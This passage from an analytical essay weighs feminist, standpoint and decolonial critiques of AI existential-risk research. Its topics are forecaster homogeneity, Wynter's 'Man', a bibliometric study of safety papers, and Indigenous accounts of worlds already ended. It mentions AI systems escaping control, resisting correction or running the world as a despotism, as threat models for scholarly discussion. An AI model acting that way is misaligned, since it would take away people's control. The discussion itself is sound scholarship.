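The second premise is plausible in general, but the direction of the effect is a problem for critics. In the research on the white male effect, more comfortable people tended to be less alarmed. Among effective altruists, involvement in the movement predicted concern about AI far better than gender did. The most important things the forecasters share may be their reading, friends and employers. A critic can call this a social position too, but the demographic charge describes a different one. A panel with equal numbers of men and women from every continent would have the same problem if all its members had learned about AI from the same books.

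The third premise fits the core of the field, though it fits many of the field's opponents about as well. People who share this background still disagree about the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject-matter experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, and encouraged them to persuade one another about long-term risks. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The organizers recruited neither group for its experience of oppression, and the two medians still differed by a factor of about eight.

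The conclusion can be stated more exactly with a little statistics. Suppose that each forecaster's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. If *n* forecasters average their estimates, the variance of the remaining error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

When the errors are independent (ρ = 0), a hundred forecasters reduce the variance to a hundredth of a single forecaster's. When ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.505σ², slightly worse than the 0.5σ² from two independent forecasters. Adding more people of the same kind barely helps after that, and their agreement may give them unwarranted confidence. So Cremer and Kemp have good reason to worry about homogeneity. But the formula doesn't determine the direction of the shared error. Forecasters who all overrate clever machines will exaggerate the danger, while those who have all lived under stable institutions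 may underrate how badly things can go. Someone who knows only that the group is homogeneous should trust its estimate less, but has no reason to lower it rather than raise it.

Researchers can measure how correlated forecasters' errors are on short-run questions, but not on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of the tournament's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, so the participants' errors on short-run questions canceled out to a useful extent.

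### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Many critics go further and say that the group's social position explains away its alarm. This is a debunking argument, which generally has three steps. First, some process, such as a culture or a source of funding, led people to a belief. Second, it would have done so whether or not the belief was true. Therefore, the belief is unjustified unless they have other grounds for it.

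The critics' argument depends mostly on its second step, that this group would have become alarmed about AI even if there had been nothing to fear, but they seldom argue for it. In its favor, people who build careers on a danger have a motive to keep finding it, and the worry began decades before there were capable systems. On the other hand, many people in the field adjust their judgments to evidence. METR's reviewers, whose job is to look for catastrophic risk, still accepted Anthropic's low risk rating, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, which would have mattered less to them if their background had dictated their conclusions.

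Even a successful debunking argument does not show that the belief is false. If a thermometer that reads 39 degrees turns out to be broken, the patient may still have a fever, and the doctor has to check with another instrument. In this dispute, that means examining the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp accept this about the field's moral outlook, writing that representativeness "says nothing" about whether the field's philosophical foundations are right or wrong. They object that relying on one unrepresentative approach is risky when so much is uncertain.

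People on both sides of the dispute also have motives that could be used to debunk their beliefs. An executive who dismisses the danger stands to lose money if governments regulate AI, and a critic whose field competes with AI safety for funds and attention has an interest too. If such motives discredit a belief, they discredit most of the beliefs in the dispute, and the arguments still have to be weighed.

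It is also hard to say whose standpoint would do better. By Wylie's test, people on the margins have an advantage on particular subjects, above all on how power works close up. It is not obvious that anyone's social experience reveals what goals a training method will instill in a machine that doesn't exist yet. But the case for AI catastrophe also depends on the premises that companies and governments will miss the warning signs or fail to act on them, and that people who lose control will not get it back. Workers whose safety complaints changed nothing, or communities that have lived through a loss of self-government, may know things about this that a machine-learning researcher in San Francisco doesn't. Harding would extend the point to the machines, since people choose their training data, tasks and release dates. Such knowledge could raise estimates of the risk as easily as lower them,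 because someone who has watched institutions ignore the people they harm has little reason to expect them to catch a dangerous system in time.

### The record of AI forecasts

If forecasters' social position distorts their judgment about AI, the distortion might show up in predictions whose outcomes are now known. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem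 in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Todd co-founded a careers organization in the effective altruism movement, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also says his own predictions of AI progress were too slow. In 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

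Other checks found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved) but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey of AI scientists and judged their forecasts, on the whole, "just right". Some of the best-known alarmed forecasters expected too much progress. In their scenario, AI 2027, AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Even so, the scenario is among the most accurate in Todd's comparison.

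This record counts against one popular form of the critique, which holds that insiders exaggerate what AI can do because they are caught up in their own hype. The people nearest the technology judged the speed of progress more accurately than the public did. They had advantages one would expect from Wylie's account, such as familiarity with the systems and, for company leaders, knowledge of unreleased models. But the record does not test standpoint theory. The public is not a marginalized group that has thought critically about its situation, superforecasters are even further from being one, and nobody appears to have scored the forecasts of the people standpoint theorists have in mind.

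Someone could predict benchmarks and revenue accurately and still be badly wrong about catastrophe. Such accuracy is relevant to whether developers will build systems powerful enough to overcome human institutions. Underestimates of progress suggest that this could happen sooner than most people thought, which would also leave less time for precautions. But a system's high score in mathematics is little evidence of which goals it has, whether it would resist correction, or whether people would stop it.

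The forecasting tournament provides some direct evidence that the two skills are separate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and that accuracy on those questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Better forecasters may not help soon, either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions about what would follow from a given event.

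### Better ways to ask

The critique gives good reasons to change how researchers produce and report these estimates. Forecasters can state their assumptions next to their numbers. A reader who thinks governments could enforce a moratorium can then see how much an estimate depends on the assumption that they couldn't. Cremer and Kemp ask for this, and also for research on the likelihood of extinction to be separated from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Organizers could also ask for a separate probability for each premise in the case for AI catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers could then lead on the goals of trained systems, while people who have dealt with regulators, workplaces and failed states from positions of little power could lead on whether anyone would act on a warning. If panelists write down their estimates before discussing them, and organizers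 publish the spread along with the median, readers can also see disagreement that an average conceals.

Cremer and Kemp make a bolder claim for wider panels, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. This result is weaker support than it seems, because the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all recognize a better solution once one of them finds it, while a panel on AI catastrophe has no such way to tell which member is right. The model's problem-solvers also differ in their methods, and people of different races and genders may or may not differ in that way. Stronger reasons for wider panels are Harding's point that outsiders ask questions insiders don't think of, and the chance that the members' errors will be less correlated.

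Cremer and Kemp propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate on measures against existential risk before governments adopt them. The proposal doesn't depend on citizens being good forecasters, because people who will bear a risk have a claim to decide whether it is worth taking.

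## Who is meant by humanity

People who warn about AI usually say it threatens humanity. Some critics object that these people have one kind of person in mind when they say "humanity" and mistake that person's safety for everyone's. Many of the critics take this idea from Sylvia Wynter, who wrote about colonialism and the history of ideas rather than machines.

### Wynter's argument

In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) starts from the claim that every society has a working definition of what a human being is and what makes someone a good one. She argues that people invent these definitions but experience them as facts, because they read them into something beyond human control, such as the stars. In medieval Europe, human beings were defined as sinners in need of redemption, and celibate clergy ranked above lay people as spirit ranked above flesh. Astronomy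 seemed to confirm this ranking, since it held that perfect heavens circled a base, motionless earth.

In Wynter's account, the modern West replaced the Christian definition of the human with one she calls Man, which has had two versions. Renaissance humanists redefined the human as a rational subject of the state. As Europeans conquered the Americas and enslaved Africans, they cast Indigenous Americans and Africans as Man's irrational opposite. Since the nineteenth century, Man has been a biological and economic creature whose success supposedly proves that evolution selected him. His opposites are now Black and colonized people, along with the poor and the jobless. Wynter also credits these redefinitions with making the physical and biological sciences possible.

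The third step is that Man "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". People forget that Man is one definition of the human among many and take him for the whole species. As a result, in the fourth step, people treat whatever secures Man's well-being as securing everyone's, although that well-being belongs to what Wynter calls the "Western and westernized" global middle classes. A banker in Lagos can qualify as Man, while an unemployed white miner in Kentucky qualifies only in part, so counting the white men in a movement doesn't show whether its members think this way.

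The first step generalizes broadly from a few histories, and Wynter offers it as a hypothesis. Critics of AI need only the weaker claim that influential people in the West have often treated one sort of person as the standard. The people who made the mostly light-skinned test sets for face analysis did this. The last step needs evidence in each case, because a measure designed for some people may also serve others, as when a flood barrier that a city builds for its financial district also keeps the surrounding streets dry.

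### "Threat to humanity" and "human values"

Wynter herself has applied the argument to global warming. In a conversation published in *Sylvia Wynter* (McKittrick, 2015), she discusses a 2007 magazine report, based on the work of a UN climate panel, that attributed the warming to human activities. Wynter objects that the Masai of East Africa have nothing to do with it. She says the "we" who caused the warming are the middle classes of the West and those elsewhere who live like them. She borrows a question from the philosopher Jacques Derrida: "But who, 'we'?" She fears that scientists who mistake this group for the species will propose remedies based on the same economic thinking that caused the problem, and that the poor will suffer most from them.

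Wynter still takes the danger seriously. She repeats Einstein's warning that humanity is drifting toward "unparalleled catastrophe", and she wants a "we" that actually includes everyone. Critics who use her work to dismiss talk of extinction contradict her own view.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applies the argument to AI. One of its examples is Geoffrey Hinton's remark to *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing us was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Read literally, the remark compares the size of two dangers, but it also separates humanity from the people who suffer discrimination. Silva and Oduro think such language turns harm to Man into catastrophe and harm to Black people into mere bias.

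Toby Ord proposes that we first minimize existential risk and then take our time deciding what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp respond with Derrida's question, "Who is 'we'?", apparently without having Wynter in mind. They also see a problem with the order of the steps, since nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. Until the long discussion takes place, that idea has to come from somebody's values.

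AI safety researchers often describe their task as aligning machines with human values, as if there were one set. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the feminist technology podcast The Good Robot, the guests point out that people have struggled to align their values with one another's, let alone with those of animals. Mollema accuses AI developers of passing off Western values as universal and describes an alternative by Mhlambi and Tiribelli. They start from Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, rather than from the self-governing individual. In *Identifying Potential Inlets of Man in the Artificial Intelligence Development Process*, Workman and Dancy (2024) look for the points in development where Wynter's Man enters an AI system, beginning with the developers' choice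 of a problem to solve.

The criticism is stronger against the phrase "human values" than against "threat to humanity". Nearly everyone has an interest in not being killed, but people disagree deeply about how to live, so any list of human values will favor some people over others.

### A test on 69,290 papers

Most uses of Wynter's argument rely on interpreting phrases like Hinton's. Silva and Oduro also tried to test it quantitatively. They derived three expectations from her work and stated in advance what findings would contradict them. First, as safety research grew, research on racial harm would remain absent from the conferences where safety research appeared. Second, safety researchers would rely on measurements of models, with little evidence from people. Third, writers would describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem, even when safety measures caused it.

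The analysis covered 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language technology and three ethics. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other, based on its title and abstract. A second version of the model then reread the 8,374 candidates for safety or ethics, dropped those that only touched on the subject, and coded the rest in detail.

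Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). It overtook ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. The two groups of abstracts differ sharply:

| What the abstracts contain | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Any mention of race | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Black or African-diaspora communities by name | 0 papers | 77 papers |
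| Automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Studies of people | 1% | 11% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Six of the eight safety papers that mention race do so only to describe a dataset. Silva and Oduro counted 254 papers across both fields that focus on race. The three ethics conferences published 55% of these, but only 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Silva and Oduro conclude that all three expectations hold and that the "us" safety researchers want to protect is Man.

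Some of the contrast comes from their definitions. They define ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people, which helps explain why most ethics abstracts mention such harms. They also classify work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. More importantly, an abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk doesn't count as mentioning harm to people, even if it warns that everyone might die. Counting such abstracts would raise the 11%, though perhaps not by much, since few of the papers deal with catastrophe directly.

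Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions produce part of the result, and offer three checks meant to be independent of the labels. One is where research on race appears, which they can establish without deciding what counts as safety. But only 30 of the almost 53,000 papers published at the four machine-learning conferences focused on race, which points to neglect by machine learning as a whole. Another check is the vocabulary that writers use for racial harm. This check partly depends on the labels, because the model that coded the vocabulary had been told whether each paper was classed as safety or ethics. "Bias" and "discrimination" are also the usual words for the subject.

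The remaining check counts how often safety papers mention race, so its result still depends on which papers are classified as safety papers. But that classification is a weaker explanation for why none of the 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness discusses race substantially, since that category explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs.

None of the safety abstracts named Black communities, though about 40 would have at the 1.8% rate found in ethics papers. If safety abstracts seldom name any group of people, this may reflect a habit of writing about models rather than a disregard for Black people in particular. Counting how often they name women, children or Americans would help settle this. A follower of Wynter could answer that leaving the person unnamed is how Man works, because writers who don't specify the user tend to imagine the standard one. Supporting this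 answer would require a case in which designing for an unspecified user hurts specific people.

Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection report such cases, in which filters for toxic language, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. Developers meant these tools to protect everyone, but the tools worked worse for an identifiable group. These few papers, and the safety policies of leading AI companies, which Silva and Oduro also review, support Wynter's last step better than the large totals do. The policies commit companies to act when a model could help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, or could escape control. Except for NVIDIA's and Cohere's, they include no similar commitment for discrimination, however widespread.

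Another figure in the study fits poorly with its conclusion. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) belong to the subfields most directly concerned with catastrophe: controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Research on what happens inside models, attacks that expose their weaknesses, and alignment training make up 72%. A field preoccupied with extinction would presumably publish more about it. Silva and Oduro themselves find the number surprising.

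There are two likely explanations. The collection leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, and by Silva and Oduro's own account the safety community developed mainly outside universities. Researchers who study the insides of models may also have catastrophe in mind without saying so in an abstract. Either way, these papers show a technical literature that rarely mentions people of any kind. Too few of them discuss a catastrophe at all to show that the field ranks Man's catastrophes above other people's.

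More than 98% of the AI ethics abstracts in the study don't name Black communities either, though the coding missed some that only imply them, with phrases such as "dark-skinned patients". Silva and Oduro don't present AI ethics as a model, and they cite earlier work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that used Wynter's ideas to criticize the field.

### A people destroyed, and a future under the values of a few

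Bostrom classifies a disaster that destroys one people but spares the rest of the species as local, not existential. Schuster and Woods object on The Good Robot podcast that the field's founding texts treat past genocides as minor beside an imagined extinction. Some scholars go further and describe colonization as an apocalypse that has already happened. A defender can reply that Bostrom's definition classifies disasters by scope and doesn't rank anyone's life below anyone else's, since the loss of every Swiss person would be just as "local" as the loss of every Masai.

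This reply works for extinction but not for the rest of Bostrom's definition. If a plague killed two billion people in the countries that make the world's computer chips, medicines and power stations, and industry never recovered, it would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. A plague that killed two billion people in countries the industrial economy can do without would not be. The definition mentions no race or nation, but whether a disaster qualifies can depend on how much its victims contributed to technology. This comes close to what Wynter means by Man. Cremer and Kemp argue that a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would also count as an existential catastrophe under the definition, and they doubt that many people would agree.

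Suppose that humanity survives, and AI systems run the world indefinitely according to the values of the few people who built them. Everyone has enough to eat, but no one outside that group can change anything important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) judges outcomes by whether people survive biologically, whether they keep a sufficiently capable civilization, and whether they retain "meaningful human agency". Whether this outcome meets the third criterion depends on which humans the analyst has in mind. The builders still have agency, so in a literal sense humans remain in control.

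Bostrom's category of flawed realization could cover such a world, but somebody would have to judge it flawed, and the builders probably wouldn't. Wynter's concept is most useful here because it prompts the analyst to ask whose agency survived. Defenders of the existential-risk framing could easily adopt the correction by defining loss of control as the loss of most people's say over the future, whether power passes to machines or to a few of their owners.

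### When nobody is spared

An extinction that kills everyone affects the whole species, not only those counted as Man. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, an essay by a critic of the field, notes that most people probably take "existential risk" to mean this kind of extinction rather than Bostrom's broader sense. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes making extinction the term's primary meaning because most current discussion is about extinction.

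With this narrower meaning, defenders have a strong reply to the critics. Extinction is the one harm that would kill everyone, including the jobless and the colonized as well as the investors, whatever picture of a human being a speaker has in mind. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gave a blunt version of this reply in 2023. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once we are all extinct, the other issues cease to matter.

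The reply refutes the charge that "threat to humanity" is only a grand name for a threat to Man, at least when the speaker means extinction. Cremer and Kemp largely grant the point, since they expect most people to agree that humanity should avoid extinction but to disagree about which futures are worth protecting beyond that. One can also object to extinction without a theory about future generations. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

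Critics reply that preventing extinction would not necessarily save everyone, because it only requires that some people survive. A shelter that kept ten thousand people alive would prevent extinction even if eight billion others died outside it, and its builders would have to choose the ten thousand. This is separate from the question of who would be most exposed along the way.

Prevention can also burden people who had no part in planning it. Schuster and Woods describe a lecture by a well-known scholar of existential risk, whom they don't name, about making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. They point out that many such volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and say they heard nothing in the lecture about asking for those people's consent. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's argument that preventing civilization-ending technologies may require surveilling and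 policing everyone in the world, and warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

These examples don't count equally against all of AI safety. Shelters and volcanoes have little to do with most of its work. A developer who decides after testing not to build a dangerous model protects a herder in Tanzania as fully as an engineer in San Francisco. But universal surveillance would fall hardest on people whom the police already distrust.

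## What counts as the end of a world

Extinction would end the world for everyone, but many Indigenous writers hold that their peoples' worlds have already ended. For them, the catastrophe is in the past or still going on, and people who speak of it only as a future danger leave them out. Most of this writing is about climate change, but it bears on AI because existential-risk researchers apply the same idea of catastrophe whatever the cause.

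### Catastrophes that have already happened

In the nineteenth century, the United States forced some Potawatomi people to move about 1,000 miles, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. In *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2019) gives this removal as an example of a human-caused ecological catastrophe that Indigenous peoples have already been through.

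In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), Whyte argues that colonized peoples have already endured what others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, species loss and forced relocation. He thinks his ancestors would see the present as dystopian fiction in which their own people have "dramatically curtailed collective agency", because the United States rules over their descendants, who have worse health, less wealth and little power to protect the land around them.

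On Whyte's account, a people's world consists largely of the relationships through which its members govern themselves and live with the land, so it can end without anyone dying. Whyte doesn't treat change itself as a catastrophe, since a people can adopt new customs without losing that world. The Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, describe their history as one of constant migration, and they used to shift political authority between clans, bands and villages as the seasons changed. Whyte guesses that the loss of old customs would trouble the ancestors less than the disempowerment of women and the lack of consent and trust between peoples.

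A people can survive the loss of its world. The Menominee once lived across 10 million acres around the Great Lakes, until the United States confined them to a reservation one-fiftieth of that size. There they built a timber business that harvests the forest without exhausting it. Whyte quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse".

The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro make a similar argument about South America. In *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), they distinguish two ways of imagining the end: a "world without us", in which humans are gone, and an "us without world", in which people outlive the world they belonged to. The second phrase fits the survivors of the European conquest. Wark (2017), in *Eduardo Viveiros de Castro*, reports that Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call Indigenous Americans "veritable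 end-of-the-world experts". *On Wor(l)ds and Pandemics* adds the case of the Taino, the first Indigenous society that Europeans invaded. It argues that the smallpox that destroyed their world was, for them, a global pandemic.

These critiques do not rule out a worldwide disaster. In *The Ends of the World*, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro (2017) expect the ecological crisis to reach everyone in one way or another, but they object to talk of a single "we" facing its first catastrophe. In *Earth beyond repair*, Gergan, Smith and Vasudevan similarly criticize American disaster films for attributing catastrophe to a universal human frailty, which obscures who in particular is responsible. The sentence "humanity may lose control of AI" also obscures responsibility, since only a few companies are building the systems.

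### Mitchell and Chaudhury on the literature of extinction

In a 2020 article, "Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'", Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury apply this criticism to writing about human extinction. They contrast "white apocalyptic visions" with the futures that Black and Indigenous people and other people of color imagine. They examine, among other texts, a chapter by the economist Robin Hanson in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson quotes what they write about him and replies. He picked the passages he objects to, so they may not show the article at its best.

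In his chapter, Hanson considers how humanity could recover if only about a hundred people survived a disaster. They would be too few to support industry, or perhaps even farming, and might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. He therefore suggests stocking a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" who are "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it is safe to come out. They could take turns in the refuge and otherwise live simply in a protected region to keep up their skills.

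Mitchell and Chaudhury read Hanson's chapter as ranking societies, with foragers at the bottom and the modern West at the top. They argue that many writers on the end of the world want to rebuild or "improve" existing power structures afterwards, and treat people of color as "instruments or objects of sacrifice" in the process. They conclude that Hanson, in his discussion of the refuge, "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving people of color so that whiteness can regenerate.

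Hanson answers that he meant to hire these people, as a hiker might hire a guide, and to pay them enough to gain their consent. He says he didn't much care about their race, and asks how repopulating the earth with people of color would promote whiteness.

He is right about slavery, since nothing in the passage mentions force and "disciplined" most naturally means patient. Mitchell and Chaudhury could defend "whiteness" as naming a way of life rather than a skin color, much as Wynter uses "Man". Their criticism would then be that Hanson wants to restore industrial society, which is far from literal enslavement.

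The text partly supports that milder criticism. Hanson describes foraging as the start of a path that leads through farming back to industry, and he doesn't discuss whether the foragers would want to follow it. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro also think that people outside industrial society may be well equipped to outlive it, but in Wark's summary, they see slower societies as an image of the future rather than its first stage. Hanson's refuge would prevent extinction even if its inhabitants chose to remain foragers.

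A few passages from one chapter can't establish what a whole literature assumes. The emphasis on technological maturity in Bostrom's definition is better evidence. Some critical scholars also distrust the alternative. Chipato and Chandler warn that Indigenous, Black and decolonial visions of the future can repeat the modern habits of governing and assimilating people that they are meant to escape.

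### Three definitions and three cases

Bostrom's definition depends on whether humanity has permanently lost most of its potential. Whyte, like Danowski and Viveiros de Castro, holds that a people's world can end while humanity survives. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh focuses on how a catastrophe comes about.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes the assumption that an existential catastrophe must be what Toby Ord calls "a single decisive event", such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has nearly ended rational public debate, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of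 the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they make it so fragile that a modest shock could set off failures that spread from one system to the next. The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no indication of how likely such a collapse is.

Kasirzadeh keeps the usual standard for an existential catastrophe, which is extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Surveillance of a minority is relevant to this hypothesis because it could contribute to such an outcome for everyone. If it ruined only the minority, it would not be an existential catastrophe. Critics who want present harms taken seriously may therefore welcome the hypothesis but find that it addresses less of their concern than they hoped.

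| Case | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Destruction of a people's world | Decisive or accumulative catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonization of the Americas | No, because humanity as a whole survived and kept developing | Yes, for each people that lost its land and self-government | No, judged by its outcome, though it happened gradually |
| Lasting AI-run despotism | Yes, if it is permanent and drastically limits what humanity can become | Yes, for each people that loses control of its common life, even if the regime later falls | Yes, if humanity cannot recover; it could begin suddenly or gradually |
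| Human extinction | Yes, unless worthwhile machine successors count as survivors | Yes, for every people at once | Yes, whether sudden or gradual |

The definitions differ most sharply over the colonization of the Americas. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite an estimate that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population. These deaths were not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because the rest of the species survived and later industrialized.

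Whether a despotism counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose AI systems rule the world for 300 years, suppress every form of local self-government, and then break down. Humanity recovers, so neither Bostrom nor Kasirzadeh would have to call those centuries an existential catastrophe. Many peoples might not recover, because by then nobody would remember their languages or how they had governed themselves. A despotism that never ended would meet both Bostrom's definition and Kasirzadeh's general standard, although a permanently stable regime doesn't quite fit the accumulative hypothesis, which ends in a collapse.

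All three definitions count human extinction, except possibly Bostrom's in one case. If AI systems killed everyone but then lived well themselves, his broad sense of "humanity" might include them, so his definition might not count this as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh avoids the problem by writing about "humanity". For someone who cares about the future of the Menominee, the machines' flourishing would not make up for the loss.

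### Is the loss of a people's world as grave as extinction?

The case against the narrower definitions has two premises: that destroying a people's way of life is as grave in kind as extinction, and that a theory of catastrophe that ignores such destruction is defective.

A good argument for the first premise starts from why extinction seems worse than a very large number of deaths. One common answer is that extinction would also end something that many generations had built and later ones would have continued. The same is true of the end of a people. Whyte explains that the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant, and that Indigenous people often ask how to return their ancestors' gifts and become good ancestors themselves. Once a people is gone, nobody is left to do either. The Jurupixuna, an Amazonian people whom a Portuguese expedition drew in the late eighteenth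 century, are now extinct (according to a caption in Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's essay), and their loss is as final as the loss of humanity would be.

Abolition destroyed the way of life of slaveholders in the American South, and hardly anyone now would call that a catastrophe. The premise must therefore at least exclude ways of life that depended on dominating other people. Whyte's account can accommodate this exclusion because he puts so much weight on consent.

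Whether a people survives also matters. The Menominee lost most of their land, but they survived and have since managed a forest, founded a college and argued for their sovereignty. After extinction, nobody could do any of this. The premise is therefore more convincing for peoples who no longer exist than for those who lived through the loss of their world. Even where the losses are of the same kind, extinction would be much larger, because it would end every people's world, including the worlds of peoples who have already survived one ending.

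The second premise counts more against the existential-risk framing than against Bostrom's definition, which sorts disasters by scope without ranking their victims. But if someone uses the definition to decide what deserves attention first, the ruin of a people matters only as far as it affects humanity's prospects. Those who present extinction or takeover as the chief reason to govern AI use the definition this way.

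### What a wider definition would lose

Defenders can reply that a wider definition would blur the line between harms people can recover from and those they can't. Governments usually learn from disasters, as engineers do when a bridge collapses, but nobody could learn from extinction, so precautions against it have to work the first time. If "existential catastrophe" covered both the removal of the Potawatomi and the death of everyone on Earth, the term would no longer refer only to dangers that allow no second attempt.

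This is a good reason to keep the distinction, but people can keep it and still say whose potential they mean. A disaster could be called existential for a group if it destroys the group or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. This is roughly Bostrom's definition when the group is humanity, and it is close to Whyte's concern when the group is the Menominee. Peterson (2018), in *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World*, notes that Danowski and Viveiros de Castro describe the end of the world as a "fractal" event, one that happens at different scales. Recovery then has to be judged separately for each group. Humanity recovered from the conquest of the Americas, the Jurupixuna did not, and the Menominee recovered in part, on a fiftieth of their land.

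Defenders can also cite this history as precedent for a loss of control to AI, since whole societies have lost nearly everything to more powerful newcomers. It is good evidence that a people can lose control of its land and government for centuries, but weaker evidence about extinction, which, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out, would require events that are historically very improbable or unprecedented. It also doesn't establish whether AI systems would behave like colonists, who wanted land and labor. And conquest took generations of disease, war and forced removal, so it is a better precedent for the accumulative hypothesis than for a sudden takeover.

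### Flawed realization

A last reply is that Bostrom's definition can already include some of the critics' cases as "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a form whose flaws cannot be fixed.

Singh and Vale apply the category to a future of widespread misery, but it could also cover a comfortable one. Suppose AI systems provided everyone with food and medicine and settled questions of land, law and schooling in the same way everywhere, and within a few generations every small language and self-governing people had disappeared permanently. Someone who thinks much of humanity's value lies in the variety of its peoples could call this a flawed realization without changing the definition.

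The colonization of the Americas does not itself count as what Bostrom calls a flawed realization, because humanity has not reached technological maturity and people can still remedy some of the damage, for instance by returning land. Colonization could at most be an early stage of one, if AI made the resulting inequalities permanent. Bostrom's category therefore covers the future the critics fear but not the past catastrophes on which they base their argument. Even for the future, anyone using the category has to decide how much humanity loses when one people disappears, and the definition gives no way to measure that.

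## Longtermism and the weighing of future lives against present ones

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority and, in its strong form, the overriding one. Many longtermists measure the loss from human extinction by the number of good lives it would prevent. Feminist and decolonial critics object that this way of counting makes people who need help now look unimportant.

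### The expected-value argument

Bostrom set out the calculation in his 2013 paper. Suppose the earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. Then 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could still live on it, even if nobody ever settles space or runs minds on computers. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

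10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives in expectation, which means the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in their probability. That is 100 million lives.

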